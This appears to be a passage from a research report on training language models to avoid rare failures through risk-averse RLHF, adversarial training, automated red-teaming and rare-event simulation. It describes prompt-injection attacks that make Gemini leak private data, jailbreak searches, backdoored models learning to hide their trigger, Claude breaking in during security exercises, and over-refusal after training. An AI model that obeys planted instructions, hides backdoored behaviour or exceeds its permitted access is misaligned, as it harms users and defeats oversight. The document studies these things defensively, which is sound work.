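
Chaudhary and colleagues tested CVaR on language models in a method they call risk-averse RLHF. Most of their experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. It had to complete film reviews with a positive sentiment, and complete Wikipedia discussion comments and passages of web text without being toxic. Existing sentiment and toxicity classifiers served as reward models.

They first fine-tuned GPT-2 on positive or non-toxic text, so that it would produce some good completions from the start. Each round of reinforcement learning then went as follows:

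1. Draw 128 prompts and have the model write one completion for each.
2. Score the completions and keep those with the lowest returns.
3. Update the model on the ones kept, using PPO and a KL penalty.

Training used all 128 completions for the first 30 rounds. The number kept then fell steadily to a target, which it reached 95% of the way through training, and stayed there for the remaining rounds. The target was 52 completions for film reviews (α = 0.4) and 26 for Wikipedia comments (α = 0.2). Over a whole run, this schedule keeps about 73% of completions for film reviews and 62% for Wikipedia comments, so the training was only mildly risk-averse.

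The table gives average scores on the test prompts that started out most negative or toxic. Higher scores are better, and the scores for the two RLHF methods are averages over three runs.

| Task | GPT-2 | Supervised fine-tuning | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −2.61 | −2.47 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Wikipedia comments | 0.35 | 0.53 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| Web text | 1.66 | 1.15 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

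The gains on the two toxicity tasks are large compared with the variation between runs. The gain on film reviews is less certain. The standard deviation between runs was 0.37 for ordinary RLHF and 0.51 for the risk-averse version, so with three runs each the difference is only about two standard errors.

One Wikipedia prompt began "YEC is a stupid, unthinking". The ordinary RLHF model continued with more insults, including "rancid, hateful, and racist website". The risk-averse model completed the sentence as criticism of a decision, followed by a request that the other editor be accountable and fix it.

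Risk aversion made the film-review model slightly worse at predicting normal text. Its *perplexity*, which is higher when a model assigns lower probability to a passage, was 47.4 on positive reviews, compared with 44.3 for ordinary RLHF. Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average reward over 5,000 test prompts from 1.57 to 1.76, but also raised perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6.

On web text, a single run of risk-averse RLHF had an average reward of 4.58 over all the test prompts, compared with 4.29 for ordinary RLHF. This is surprising because ordinary RLHF directly optimizes average reward. It must have stopped short of the highest average it could reach, either because training ended too soon or because the KL penalty limited it. Some of the advantage of risk-averse RLHF on difficult prompts might disappear if ordinary RLHF were trained for longer or with a weaker penalty.

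Chaudhary and colleagues also tried the film-review task on GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. Risk-averse RLHF scored −1.11 on the most negative prompts, compared with −1.51 for ordinary RLHF, and perplexity rose from 22.1 to 23.0. They ran each method only once. Because memory was limited, they cut the batch size to eight and used a fine-tuned GPT-2 as the reference for the KL penalty. With a 24-hour time limit, they could train on only 70% of the training data.

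These experiments provide little evidence about rare failures. About 7% of the film-review test prompts scored below −2.8, and the "most negative" group was larger still because its cut-off was −2.5. In the training sets for the toxicity tasks, 30% of the examples were toxic. A whole film-review run generated about 25,000 completions. If failures occurred at a rate of one in 100,000 completions, a run of that size would have a 78% chance of containing none.

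The method also finds difficult prompts more than rare outputs. Each prompt gets only one completion per round, so the lowest returns come mainly from prompts that usually go badly, such as reviews that open by calling a film garbage. A prompt that gets a good completion 99 times in 100 and a terrible one once will seldom be kept.

Anyone implementing this should also check how their software sets the baseline. In the CVaR estimator, the baseline is the threshold $\hat q$, so no completion in the tail gets a positive coefficient. In Chaudhary and colleagues' PPO code, an extra output layer on the language model predicts each return, and the program then normalizes the differences between actual and predicted returns to average zero across the completions kept. Some of the worst completions in the batch therefore become more probable. That may be desirable if the completion was unusually good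 for a difficult prompt. But with a plain average as the baseline, training on policy A's two worst returns would reinforce the completion that scored −2, because −2 is better than their average of −11.

### A separate tail for each prompt

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calculates CVaR over many replies to the same prompt and then averages over prompts. Suppose two prompts get ten replies each. Every reply to the first scores −3, while nine replies to the second score 5 and one scores −2. If training pools all 20 replies and takes the worst 10%, it uses two replies to the first prompt and none to the second. If it takes the worst 10% for each prompt, it uses one reply to the first and the −2 reply to the second.

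This method suits failures that are rare outputs of ordinary-looking prompts. It doesn't help with rare inputs, because a dangerous prompt that seldom comes up in training still gets very little weight. It also takes the same fraction of replies from every prompt, whether the worst ones are dull or lethal, although a lethal reply will have more influence if its score is low enough.

Liu and colleagues sample eight prompts at a time and 32 replies to each. A small extra network predicts the threshold η for each prompt. Whenever a reply scores above η, the program raises η by one unit, and otherwise it lowers η by $1/\alpha - 1$ units. At α = 0.1, each downward step is nine units, so η settles where about one reply in ten falls below it. Replies below the threshold lose $1/\alpha$ for every point of shortfall. Those above it all get the same credit, apart from the KL penalty, so training doesn't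 favor an excellent reply over an adequate one.

They also made α adjustable after training, so the deployed model can be made more or less cautious without retraining. During training, each prompt comes with a risk level α drawn from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. A small network uses α to blend five sets of adjustments to the model's attention layers, while the original parameters stay fixed. Stating the risk level in the prompt instead worked less well, even after training.

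They compared this with separate risk-averse RLHF models, each trained at one level. In one of their three tasks, a cost model scored replies for 19 categories of harm. The table gives the results for Pythia-70M, a very small language model, averaged over five runs. Higher scores are safer, and the standard deviation between runs was about 0.2 for the trained models.

| Model | Worst 20% of replies | Worst 80% of replies |
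|---|---|---|
| Original Pythia-70M | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Risk-averse RLHF at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Risk-averse RLHF at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Risk-averse RLHF at the tested level | 8.58 | 9.21 |
| Adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 |

The adjustable model nearly matches a set of models trained separately for each level. But a single model trained at α = 0.1 does almost as well at both levels, so these results give little reason to choose a higher α. A less cautious setting should give more helpful answers or fewer refusals, but the cost model doesn't measure either. The trade-off was clear on film reviews, which were scored by the probability of positive sentiment. Training at α = 0.1 instead of 0.9 raised the average of the worst 20% from 0.29 to 0.66, but lowered the average of the worst 80% from 0.89 to 0.79.

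To check the cost model, Liu and colleagues had another language model, Gemma 4 31B, judge the safety of the replies. At α = 0.2, Gemma judged the separately trained model's replies safer than the adjustable model's 56% of the time.

They report similar results for Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but these results should carry little weight unless an odd pattern in them is explained. On the harmfulness task, they tested five separately trained risk-averse models at four risk levels, which gives 20 scores for each base model. All 20 scores for Pythia-2.8B are exactly 0.05 higher than the corresponding scores for Pythia-70M. For Llama, 18 are exactly 0.11 higher than for Pythia-70M, and the other two are 0.12 higher. Separate training runs that vary by about 0.2 would almost never line up like this. The pattern also casts doubt on the Pythia-70M scores, at least until another group repeats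 the experiment.

The reported overhead of adjustability is small. For Pythia-70M, it added 1% to the number of parameters and raised training time per 1,000 updates from 1.3 to 1.4 hours. For Pythia-2.8B, time rose from 2.4 to 3 hours and peak memory from 43 to 49 GiB. Generating 32 replies to every prompt takes a lot of compute, and still isn't enough for very rare outputs. If a prompt produces a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries, there is only a 0.3% chance that 32 replies will include one. The full run of 10,000 steps generates about 2.6 million replies, which would include two or three failures at a failure rate of one in a million.

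Liu and colleagues found no generally accepted procedure for choosing α. In other fields, people set it by regulation or by comparing results at several values, and studies of energy systems often use values between 0.01 and 0.1. Users of an adjustable model can also easily choose too little caution. The researchers recommend that high-stakes services restrict users to a tested range and record the settings users choose.

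### Risk aversion in preference games

Horwitz and colleagues apply risk measures to *preference games*, a kind of training that doesn't use a single score for each reply. The model and an opponent, usually a copy of itself, answer the same prompt, and a judge estimates the probability that people would prefer the model's reply. Ordinary training raises the average of this probability over the opponent's possible replies.

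Suppose people prefer reply A to any opposing reply 60% of the time. They prefer reply B 90% of the time against three quarters of the opposing replies, but only 10% of the time against the rest. Reply B wins 70% of the time on average, so ordinary training favours it. CVaR at α = 0.25 is 60% for reply A and 10% for reply B, so training on CVaR favours reply A. A "bad outcome" in this game means losing a comparison badly, which isn't necessarily harmful.

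In the ordinary game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so training one model against itself is enough. Risk aversion breaks this symmetry because both players can dislike the same uncertain outcome, which could have made training require much more compute. Horwitz and colleagues prove that training a single model still finds the right solution for a broad class of risk measures, including CVaR and the entropic objective. They guarantee fast convergence only if the KL penalty is strong enough relative to the distortion the risk measure introduces.

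They tested the method on PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of paired replies with labels for helpfulness and three levels of harm. They fine-tuned copies of a Llama model and compared them with eight opponents: five versions of the starting model, sampled with different amounts of randomness, and three other small models. A reply won only if a language model preferred it and a cost model rated it safer. The table gives the average win rate on the worst 12.5% of prompts, using 100 prompts of each kind.

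| Training objective | Random prompts | Helpfulness and safety conflict | Most severe harm | Low-severity harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 2.5% | 2.4% | 1.9% | 2.4% |
| Average win rate | 27.1% | 33.8% | 57.2% | 50.8% |
| Entropic, stronger setting | 37.1% | 40.3% | 60.9% | 53.6% |
| CVaR, α = 0.25 | 36.8% | 37.2% | 56.5% | 49.4% |
| CVaR, α = 0.125 | 30.8% | 34.2% | 56.8% | 48.6% |

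The entropic objective did best on every kind of prompt. CVaR helped on random prompts and those where helpfulness and safety conflicted, but not on the two sets of harmful prompts, which matter most here. Training at α = 0.125 did no better than α = 0.25 on three of the four sets, even though the test also measured the worst 12.5%. The smaller tail may have made training too noisy.

The differences are uncertain, because the worst 12.5% of 100 prompts is only about 12 prompts. On random prompts, the reported spread was 12.3 points for ordinary training and 9.5 for the entropic objective, about as large as the gap between the two methods' results. Some of the improvement could also come from extra comparisons rather than risk aversion. Training on average win rate compared each reply with one opposing reply at a time, but a risk measure needs several, since the CVaR of a single number is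 just that number.

Horwitz and colleagues also tested two versions of group distributionally robust optimisation that gave extra weight to the severity levels on which the model did worst. Both scored a few points below the best risk-averse models. The risk-averse models' win rate on safety was one to three points higher than that of a model trained on average win rate, and people would probably like their replies at least as much. Their replies to the same prompt also varied much less than the starting model's. This could help if the rare bad replies are among those that disappear, but it also leaves fewer different replies for further training to use.

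### The score has to put failures at the bottom

CVaR training relies on failures occurring in the sampled batches and on the reward model scoring them among the worst replies. The first condition already rules out many cases, and the second can fail too. A reward model trained on people's preferences may give a high score to fluent, well-organised instructions for making a poison. That reply would never enter the tail, however often the model produced it, so CVaR training would not make it less likely.

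False alarms cause the opposite problem. As with an automated judge, they can easily outnumber real failures. With a small α, the tail would then consist mostly of the reward model's mistakes, and training on them could cause over-refusal.

Developers can check both conditions before training. They can mix recorded failures with ordinary replies to the same prompts and see whether the reward model puts the failures in the worst fraction α. If they have no recorded failures, they can write some, though these may be easier to recognise than real ones. They should also generate a few dozen batches, have a more careful judge read the tails, and count the real failures. If a typical tail of 13 replies contains five, CVaR has failures to train on. If dozens of tails contain none, a smaller α won't help, and the developers need prompts or a sampling method that produces more failures.

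## Search for inputs that cause failure and train on them

When ordinary prompts produce too few failures to train on, a developer can look for prompts that produce more. Adversarial training does this in a loop:

1. Search for inputs on which the current model fails.
2. Ask a judge whether each suspected failure is real.
3. Pair the confirmed inputs with good replies and add them to the training data.
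4. Retrain the model.
5. Search again, this time against the retrained model.

One round of searching and retraining is seldom enough, because the model may learn to handle only the inputs from the first search, and slightly different ones may still cause it to fail.

### Choices at each step

The searcher can be a person, a person with software that suggests changes, or another AI model. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that sends a prompt, observes the target's response and tries again. Reinforcement learning rewards it when the target fails. In one test, attackers had to plant malicious instructions in material that the older model GPT-5.1 would read. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers.

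A model needs training to become a good attacker. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as attackers in conversations of up to five turns with GPT-4.1. The version stripped of its safety training got harmful answers to 55% of the requests in a standard test set, while the version trained to attack got harmful answers to 91%.

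The judge has to be reliable, because an attacker rewarded for every flagged output will also find the judge's mistakes. Giving the judge information that the target model lacks helps. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) tell the judge whether each prompt is harmful and what a good reply would look like. A search can also start before a good judge exists. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) trains an attacker to pursue new goals described in plain language, and needs a reliable judge only afterwards, to confirm which attacks worked.

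A3 automates the first four steps of the loop for fairly common failures, such as sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). It starts from a single example, guesses what kinds of prompt would cause similar failures, and refines its guesses from the results. For each kind, it writes 20 harmful prompts and 20 harmless counterparts. It then fine-tunes the model up to 30 times, adjusting the weight on each kind of prompt and the share of general data after each attempt. With a Llama model, A3 had to use 85% general data to preserve the model's other abilities, and sycophancy fell by only a little over two percentage points. OpenAI prioritizes attacks that still work on the current model, according to ITPro.

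A3's target was a failure rate below 5% on harmful prompts, with at most a 1% loss on tests of general ability. That target would be far too lax for catastrophic failures. Training can also stop when new failures take too much effort to find. If testers search for 40 hours and find nothing, the rule of three gives an upper bound of three failures per 40 hours, or about one every 13 hours. The bound applies only to those testers and their methods.

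When people are attacking a system, there may be no good time to stop searching for failures. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that prompt injection, in which an attacker plants malicious instructions in what a model reads, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours to search for jailbreaks that work on many different requests, and planned to keep searching throughout deployment.

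### Found failures are an unrepresentative sample

How often a search finds a failure depends on how easy that failure is to find, which may have little to do with how often it happens in deployment. Suppose a model has two failure modes. The first causes nine failures per million cases, and the search finds one example an hour. The second causes one failure per million, and the search finds ten examples an hour. The second mode then accounts for 10 of every 11 failures the search finds, but only 1 of every 10 failures in deployment.

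Importance weights could correct this in principle, but calculating them requires knowing how likely the search is to produce each input and how likely a user is to send it. When a person writes the inputs by hand, nobody knows how likely the search was to produce each one. The developer therefore has to choose the weights by judgement, perhaps giving each failure mode an equal share and then adjusting for severity.

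The attack success rate measures how often the search finds a failure, not how often the model fails in deployment. A search that succeeds half the time might be finding prompts that no ordinary user would send. Inputs that cause failure will also be far more common in the training data than in deployment, so the data needs to include harmless inputs that resemble them.

### An early test: stories without injuries

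In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tested the loop at Redwood Research on a system meant to continue fan fiction without injuring any characters. One language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. A second model, a classifier with 304 million parameters, estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury. If the estimate was too high, the system discarded the sentence and tried another. An injury meant anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, including illness and death. A "catastrophe" was a sentence that introduced an injury but got past the classifier. Human contractors judged whether sentences were injurious.

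The researchers made the classifier very cautious by choosing the lowest threshold that had little effect on the quality of the stories. It rejected any sentence with an estimated injury probability above about 0.2%, including about a quarter of harmless sentences. People comparing filtered with unfiltered continuations still preferred the filtered ones 49% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality.

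Caution did little harm to quality here because a story can continue in many acceptable ways. Ziegler told Filan that it would probably do more harm on tasks with fewer good answers. For example, a chatbot that tells a nurse what dose to give can't replace the correct dose with another.

The team first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets, each made up of three sentences and a continuation. It then attacked the classifier in three ways:

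- Contractors wrote injurious snippets by hand, watching the classifier's score until it fell below 5%.
- GPT-3 paraphrased the successful snippets. The team kept the paraphrases that still fooled the classifier, and people labelled them again.
- Contractors rewrote injurious snippets with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score.

After each attack, the team retrained the classifier with the new snippets in place of an equal number of ordinary ones. By the end, about 11% of the training data came from the attacks.

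| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary test snippets | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Estimated failures per 100,000 filtered continuations | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Failures took about twice as long to find after this training, but the failure rate on ordinary stories did not measurably improve. The 95% intervals for the two failure rates were 0 to 7.0 and 0 to 5.6 per 100,000, so the test could easily have missed a real change. Most of the system's reliability came from the cautious threshold. Without any filter, about 2,400 continuations per 100,000 contained an injury.

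The team also tried using the adversarial snippets three to five times more often in training, which made almost no difference. They tried to train a language model as the attacker too, but this failed, partly because they had no automatic way to judge its snippets. They rewarded the model for snippets on which two classifiers disagreed, but it often produced harmless snippets that one classifier had wrongly flagged, and its output lacked variety.

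A few months later, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* said that the first announcement had been too positive. A researcher using the rewriting tool had taken about 40 minutes to write a continuation in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, which was low enough to pass.

Redwood Research suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks. Contractors had reused a few simple tricks, and the team had updated the classifier only once during the tool-assisted attack. The instructions also asked contractors to push the score as low as possible, which led them to write borderline cases. One typical example only hinted that somebody's throat had been cut the day before. The classifier was therefore trained on few examples of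 obvious, gruesome injuries.

The classifier was also too small to learn much from the roughly 6,000 adversarial examples. With an ordinary 50% threshold, it would have passed more than 99% of the tool-assisted snippets kept out of training, most of which described injuries. A larger model might have done better, so the experiment doesn't show that adversarial training can't work.

Redwood Research recommended training on the worst failures and collecting attacks in many small batches, with retraining after each one. Once the classifier catches everything that looks like an attack, contractors have to write failures that look like ordinary stories. Ziegler wished the team had used a narrow definition of catastrophe for testing and a broader one for training, so that the classifier could make mistakes on borderline cases without letting a catastrophe through.

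### Larger models and automated attackers

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a similar loop that Google DeepMind used on Gemini 2.5 to stop the model from leaking private information when an email or calendar entry contained hidden instructions to do so. Automated searches produced thousands of successful attacks. To get good replies for training, the researchers added a warning to the prompt and kept the replies in which the model ignored the attack and did what the user had asked.

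Gemini 2.5 was first tested on 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, and the success rate dropped from 92% to 18%. New searches were then run against Gemini 2.5 itself. The table gives their success rates for stealing a passport number. The adversarial training had included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Search method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
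|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (natural language) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic (natural language) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search (random-looking text) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The improvement carried over fully to the calendar tool against two of the three attack methods, but hardly at all against the strongest. The two Gemini models differ in other ways too, so adversarial training may not account for all of these changes. The researchers think Gemini 2.5's greater general ability made it harder to defend against natural-language attacks. Adding a warning to the prompt as an extra defence cut TAP's success on the calendar task to 6.2%, a much larger reduction than the training had achieved.

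OpenAI reports much larger gains. It trained GPT-Red against a varied group of models that were learning to resist its attacks, then used those attacks to train GPT-5.6. Attacks that imitate the model's private reasoning worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. In test environments kept out of training, GPT-Red's direct prompt injections succeeded only 0.05% of the time. However, GPT-Red had finished training before GPT-5.6 learned from its attacks, so an attacker trained against GPT-5.6 might do better, as the new searches did against Gemini 2.5.

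### Do the failures nobody found go away too?

Adversarial training can prevent catastrophes only if removing the failures that a search finds also removes failures that the search missed. Suppose a model has ten equally common failure modes, the search reaches four of them, and training eliminates 90% of the failures in those four. Repeating the search would find 90% fewer failures, but the failure rate in deployment would fall by only 36%. If all ten modes had the same cause, it could fall by 90%.

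Some failures clearly share causes. Many prompt injections work because the model confuses material it should only read with instructions it should follow, and a model that learned to keep the two apart would resist attacks nobody has thought of yet. In the injury experiment, training on the handwritten and paraphrased snippets also made failures harder to find with the rewriting tool. Most of the snippets that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier classifiers, which suggests that training had not created many new weaknesses.

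In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods for ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark kept out of development, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But public benchmarks could already measure all ten kinds. The results show that a fix can generalize within a known kind of failure, which is easier than generalizing to an unknown one.

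Even within one kind of failure, progress can be uneven. A3 cut a Qwen model's sycophancy rate to 5.3% on categories of prompts that A3 had generated but kept out of training. On a sycophancy test written by other researchers, the rate fell only from 68% to 42%. The two tests may differ in difficulty, but 42% is still most of the original rate.

A search can keep finding the same kinds of failure, which can leave the model vulnerable to others. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained an attacker and a defender in alternation, so that each had to adapt to the other. This is meant to keep them from overfitting to each other's flaws, which *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) describes as a problem when the two train separately. The attacker still settled on a few ways of framing its requests. With the larger of two attackers, the attack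 success rate on one general set of harmful prompts fell from 23.7% to 1.7%, but on a collection of "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks, which have a different style, it fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two ways of making the attacker's word choices more random, but neither solved the problem, probably because an attacker can vary its wording without changing its strategy.

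A model can also learn to tell when it is being tested. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that adversarial training sometimes taught models that had deliberately been given a hidden bad behaviour to recognise its trigger more precisely, without removing the behaviour. This can happen because a model that behaves well on every training input gets the same low loss whether it has dropped the behaviour or only learned when to hide it.

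*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the researchers built the behaviour in on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces anything similar. It may also be possible to detect hidden behaviour without triggering it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested one method on an open reconstruction of such a model, in which a marker announcing deployment triggered the behaviour. The method found related phrases such as "you are now deployed", but none of them triggered the behaviour. This is encouraging for detection, but the test did not repeat the adversarial training, so it neither confirms nor refutes the earlier result.

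It is reasonable to expect adversarial training to remove undiscovered failures that closely resemble the ones found, but there is much less reason to expect it to remove failures with a different cause. A developer can measure how far the benefit spreads by keeping one entire search method and some failure modes out of training and using them only in the final evaluation.

### How to tell that the loop has stopped working

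The most obvious sign of trouble is that a model resists old attacks but not new ones. If Google DeepMind had tested Gemini 2.5 only on the 1,799 old attacks, it would have badly overestimated the model's resistance. A fair comparison runs the search with the same budget against the old and new models and lets it adapt to each.

Held-out prompts can miss failures when they come from the same source as the prompts used during development. Skye and Eam (2026), in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, had an AI agent repair the safety training of a small model. The agent could test its work on 338 questions any number of times, while another 337 stayed hidden until it had chosen a final version. But both sets came from the same two public collections, so they probably missed the same kinds of failure.

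A rise in over-refusal is another warning sign. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiment, the defender refused 0.8% of harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks before training. The rate rose to 4.4% after training against the smaller attacker and 11.2% after training against the larger one, which had also made the defender safer. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 became more robust without losing general ability or refusing more legitimate requests.

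A search that finds nothing is the easiest sign to misread, because the failure may still be there. Many automated searches make small changes to an input and keep those that bring the model closer to failing. Training can remove the feedback that guides these searches without removing the failure. Google DeepMind saw what may have been an example when it tested eight add-on defences for Gemini 2.0 with three search methods. In eight of the 24 combinations, a search aimed at the defended model did worse than attacks developed on the undefended one. The defended model was still vulnerable to those attacks, but the search couldn't find them.

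An attacker can also fall behind early. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that when both models started from scratch, the defender soon dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones. The defender then had few failures to learn from. Giving the attacker a head start led to a safer defender on average, although results varied widely between runs.

Developers can check whether the search has weakened by running it on an older model with known failures and seeing if it still finds them. They can also test the new model with attacks that worked on the older one. Another check is to train a harmless secret behaviour into a copy of the model, such as writing a particular word in response to an unusual kind of request, and see whether searchers who don't know about it can find it.

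Some failures would escape any practical search. Filan mentions an example from the injury paper, in which a model misbehaves only when a cryptographic hash of its input starts with 80 zeros in binary. A hash turns text into a number that looks random, so testing one input gives no hint about which others would cause a failure. With 40 zeros instead of 80, the failure would occur about once in 1.1 trillion inputs, or roughly once every 14 months at ChatGPT's volume. Researchers who didn't know the rule would have to run the model about a trillion times to find one case.

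Adversarial training depends on the search reaching the failures and the judge recognising them. Neither happened at first with Claude's break-ins during security exercises, because nobody was looking for exercises with an open internet connection and Anthropic initially attributed the incidents mainly to the test set-up. When nobody can guess the conditions that lead to a failure, developers need methods that don't depend on finding the right input. One is latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activity. Another is the broader ethical training that *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes.

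## Make failures happen more often during training

*Rare-event simulation* makes failures more frequent by a known amount, so developers can correct for the increase when they estimate the failure rate or weight each failure in the gradient. They can't do this with adversarial search, because nobody can calculate how likely the search was to produce each failure it found. People who study call centres and communication networks use rare-event simulation to estimate how often serious failures occur. The simulated failures can also serve as training data.

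### Sampling from a proposal distribution

The simplest technique is to draw cases from a proposal distribution and multiply each by its importance weight. Suppose a telecoms company earns $20,000 on a normal day and loses $2 million when a cable fails, which happens on 0.6% of days. The company wants to estimate its average daily profit using a simulator that can make cables fail on 15% of days.

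| Day | Natural rate | Simulated rate | Weight | Profit | Weight × profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cable fails | 0.006 | 0.15 | 0.04 | −$2,000,000 | −$80,000 |
| No failure | 0.994 | 0.85 | 1.169 | $20,000 | $23,388 |

If 160 of 1,000 simulated days have a failure, the estimate is

$$\frac{160 \times (-80{,}000) + 840 \times 23{,}388}{1{,}000} \approx \$6{,}850.$$

The true average is $7,880. A plain simulation of 1,000 days could easily contain three failures, which would give an average of about $13,900, or nine, which would give about $1,800. The standard error is about $4,900 for plain simulation and $1,200 for the reweighted estimate, so plain simulation needs about 18 times as many days to be equally accurate.

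When the aim is to estimate a failure probability μ, there is a perfect proposal distribution. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, give it as

$$q^*(x) = \frac{\mathbf{1}[x \text{ is a failure}]\;p(x)}{\mu}.$$

Every sample from $q^*$ is a failure with a weight of exactly μ, so a single sample is enough to estimate μ exactly. Building $q^*$ requires already knowing μ and where all the failures are, but it is a useful target. A good proposal produces mostly failures, in the same proportions as they naturally occur.

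Reweighting makes the gradient less noisy but doesn't change its expected size, so rare failures still add very little to it. To make training respond faster, the developer can combine the proposal with a large penalty, which makes the expected gradient large enough while the proposal supplies enough failures to estimate it. The developer can instead leave out the importance weights, but the model then trains as if failures were as common as they are in the simulation. As with oversampling, that may make it too cautious.

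### The cross-entropy method

Developers seldom know in advance which proposal would produce the right failures. The *cross-entropy method* learns one in rounds:

1. Draw a batch of cases from the current proposal, which starts as the natural distribution.
2. Score how close each case came to failing, and keep the worst fraction, perhaps 10%.
3. Fit a new proposal to the cases kept, counting each according to its importance weight.
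4. Repeat. Once more than 10% of a batch are real failures, keep all of them.

The weights in the third step stop the proposal from drifting towards the most extreme failures at the expense of the most likely ones.

For example, suppose a driving simulator draws the slipperiness of the road from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The car crashes if the slipperiness exceeds 4.75, which happens about once in a million runs. Slipperier roads also cause longer skids, so the length of the skid can serve as the score. If the method adjusts only the mean of the distribution, large batches give these results:

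| Round | Mean of the proposal | Cut-off for the cases kept | Share of runs that crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.28 | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 1.75 | 3.04 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 3.32 | 4.60 | 8% |
| 4 | 4.80 | 4.75 | 52% |

With 1,000 runs a round, this would produce about 600 crashes. Four thousand plain runs would have a 0.4% chance of producing even one.

The method requires a graded score. If the simulator returned only whether the car crashed, the first 1,000 runs would almost certainly contain no crashes, and there would be no data for fitting the second proposal.

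A learned proposal can also settle on one failure mode. If the car sometimes crashes because of low sun, a proposal that has moved towards icy roads may never sample those crashes. Corso and colleagues therefore learn several proposals at once and weight each sample by $p$ divided by the average of all the proposals. Including the natural distribution among $M$ proposals guarantees that no weight exceeds $M$, which limits how much a bad proposal can distort the estimate. But this doesn't help find the missing failure mode sooner, because the natural distribution rarely produces it.

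### Splitting

*Splitting* copies the runs that get closest to failure, without changing the probabilities. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) lists splitting and importance sampling as the two main methods for estimating rare events.

The method divides one very unlikely event into several moderately unlikely steps. Six successive steps, each with a probability of $10^{-1}$, have a combined probability of $10^{-6}$. For a crash, the steps could be six shrinking distances to the car in front, the last being a collision. The developer starts 1,000 runs, and about 100 of them reach the first distance. The program saves the simulator's state when a run gets there, then restarts the run from that state ten times with fresh randomness. About 100 of the new runs reach the second distance, and the program repeats the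 process from there.

The estimated probability is the product of the fractions of runs that got through each stage. If these were 0.11, 0.09, 0.10, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.10, the estimate would be 0.95 in a million. It takes 6,000 partial runs and, if the stages are independent, has a relative error of about 23%. Plain simulation would need about 18 million full runs to match that accuracy.

Language models are easy to restart partway through a reply, because the prompt and the partial reply contain everything needed to continue. Scoring partial replies is harder. Zhao and colleagues build on *twisted sequential Monte Carlo*, a relative of splitting in which a learned function estimates how likely a partial reply is to end badly. The sampler can then copy the partial replies with the highest estimates.

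Splitting has two weaknesses as a source of training data. The final 100 failures may all descend from a handful of the original runs, so many of them would begin the same way. Splitting also doesn't help with failures that give no warning. If a reply is harmless until its last sentence, there is no sign at the intermediate steps that it should be copied.

### Experiments with simulators

Most of this research comes from robotics and driving, where a simulator can run millions of cases and reliably detect a crash. Much of it uses learning to test an agent without improving the agent itself.

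Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, assumed a simulator with one adjustable setting, the frequency of rare events. Their algorithm learns the *value* of each situation, which is the total future reward expected under a fixed policy. It starts by making a rare event happen half the time, then adjusts the frequency until it matches rare events' estimated share of the total value. It uses importance weights to correct for the changed frequency.

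The first tests of the new algorithm used small random environments where a rare event had a probability of one in 1,000 and a reward of around 10,000. Standard learning took 2,300 steps for every step the new algorithm took, which gave it a 90% chance of seeing at least one rare event. The new algorithm still produced more accurate estimates, and it did nearly as well as an older method that could control every probability in the simulator.

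The second test was a telecoms network connecting ten cities, in which each link failed about once every four years. The algorithm raised each link's failure rate to about once every 54 days, and its estimates settled quickly. Standard learning eventually reached the same answer, but its estimates varied widely before that. Neither experiment changed the policy. The method also assumes that rare events don't depend on the agent's actions, which is reasonable for cable faults but not for a chatbot, whose failures come from its own outputs.

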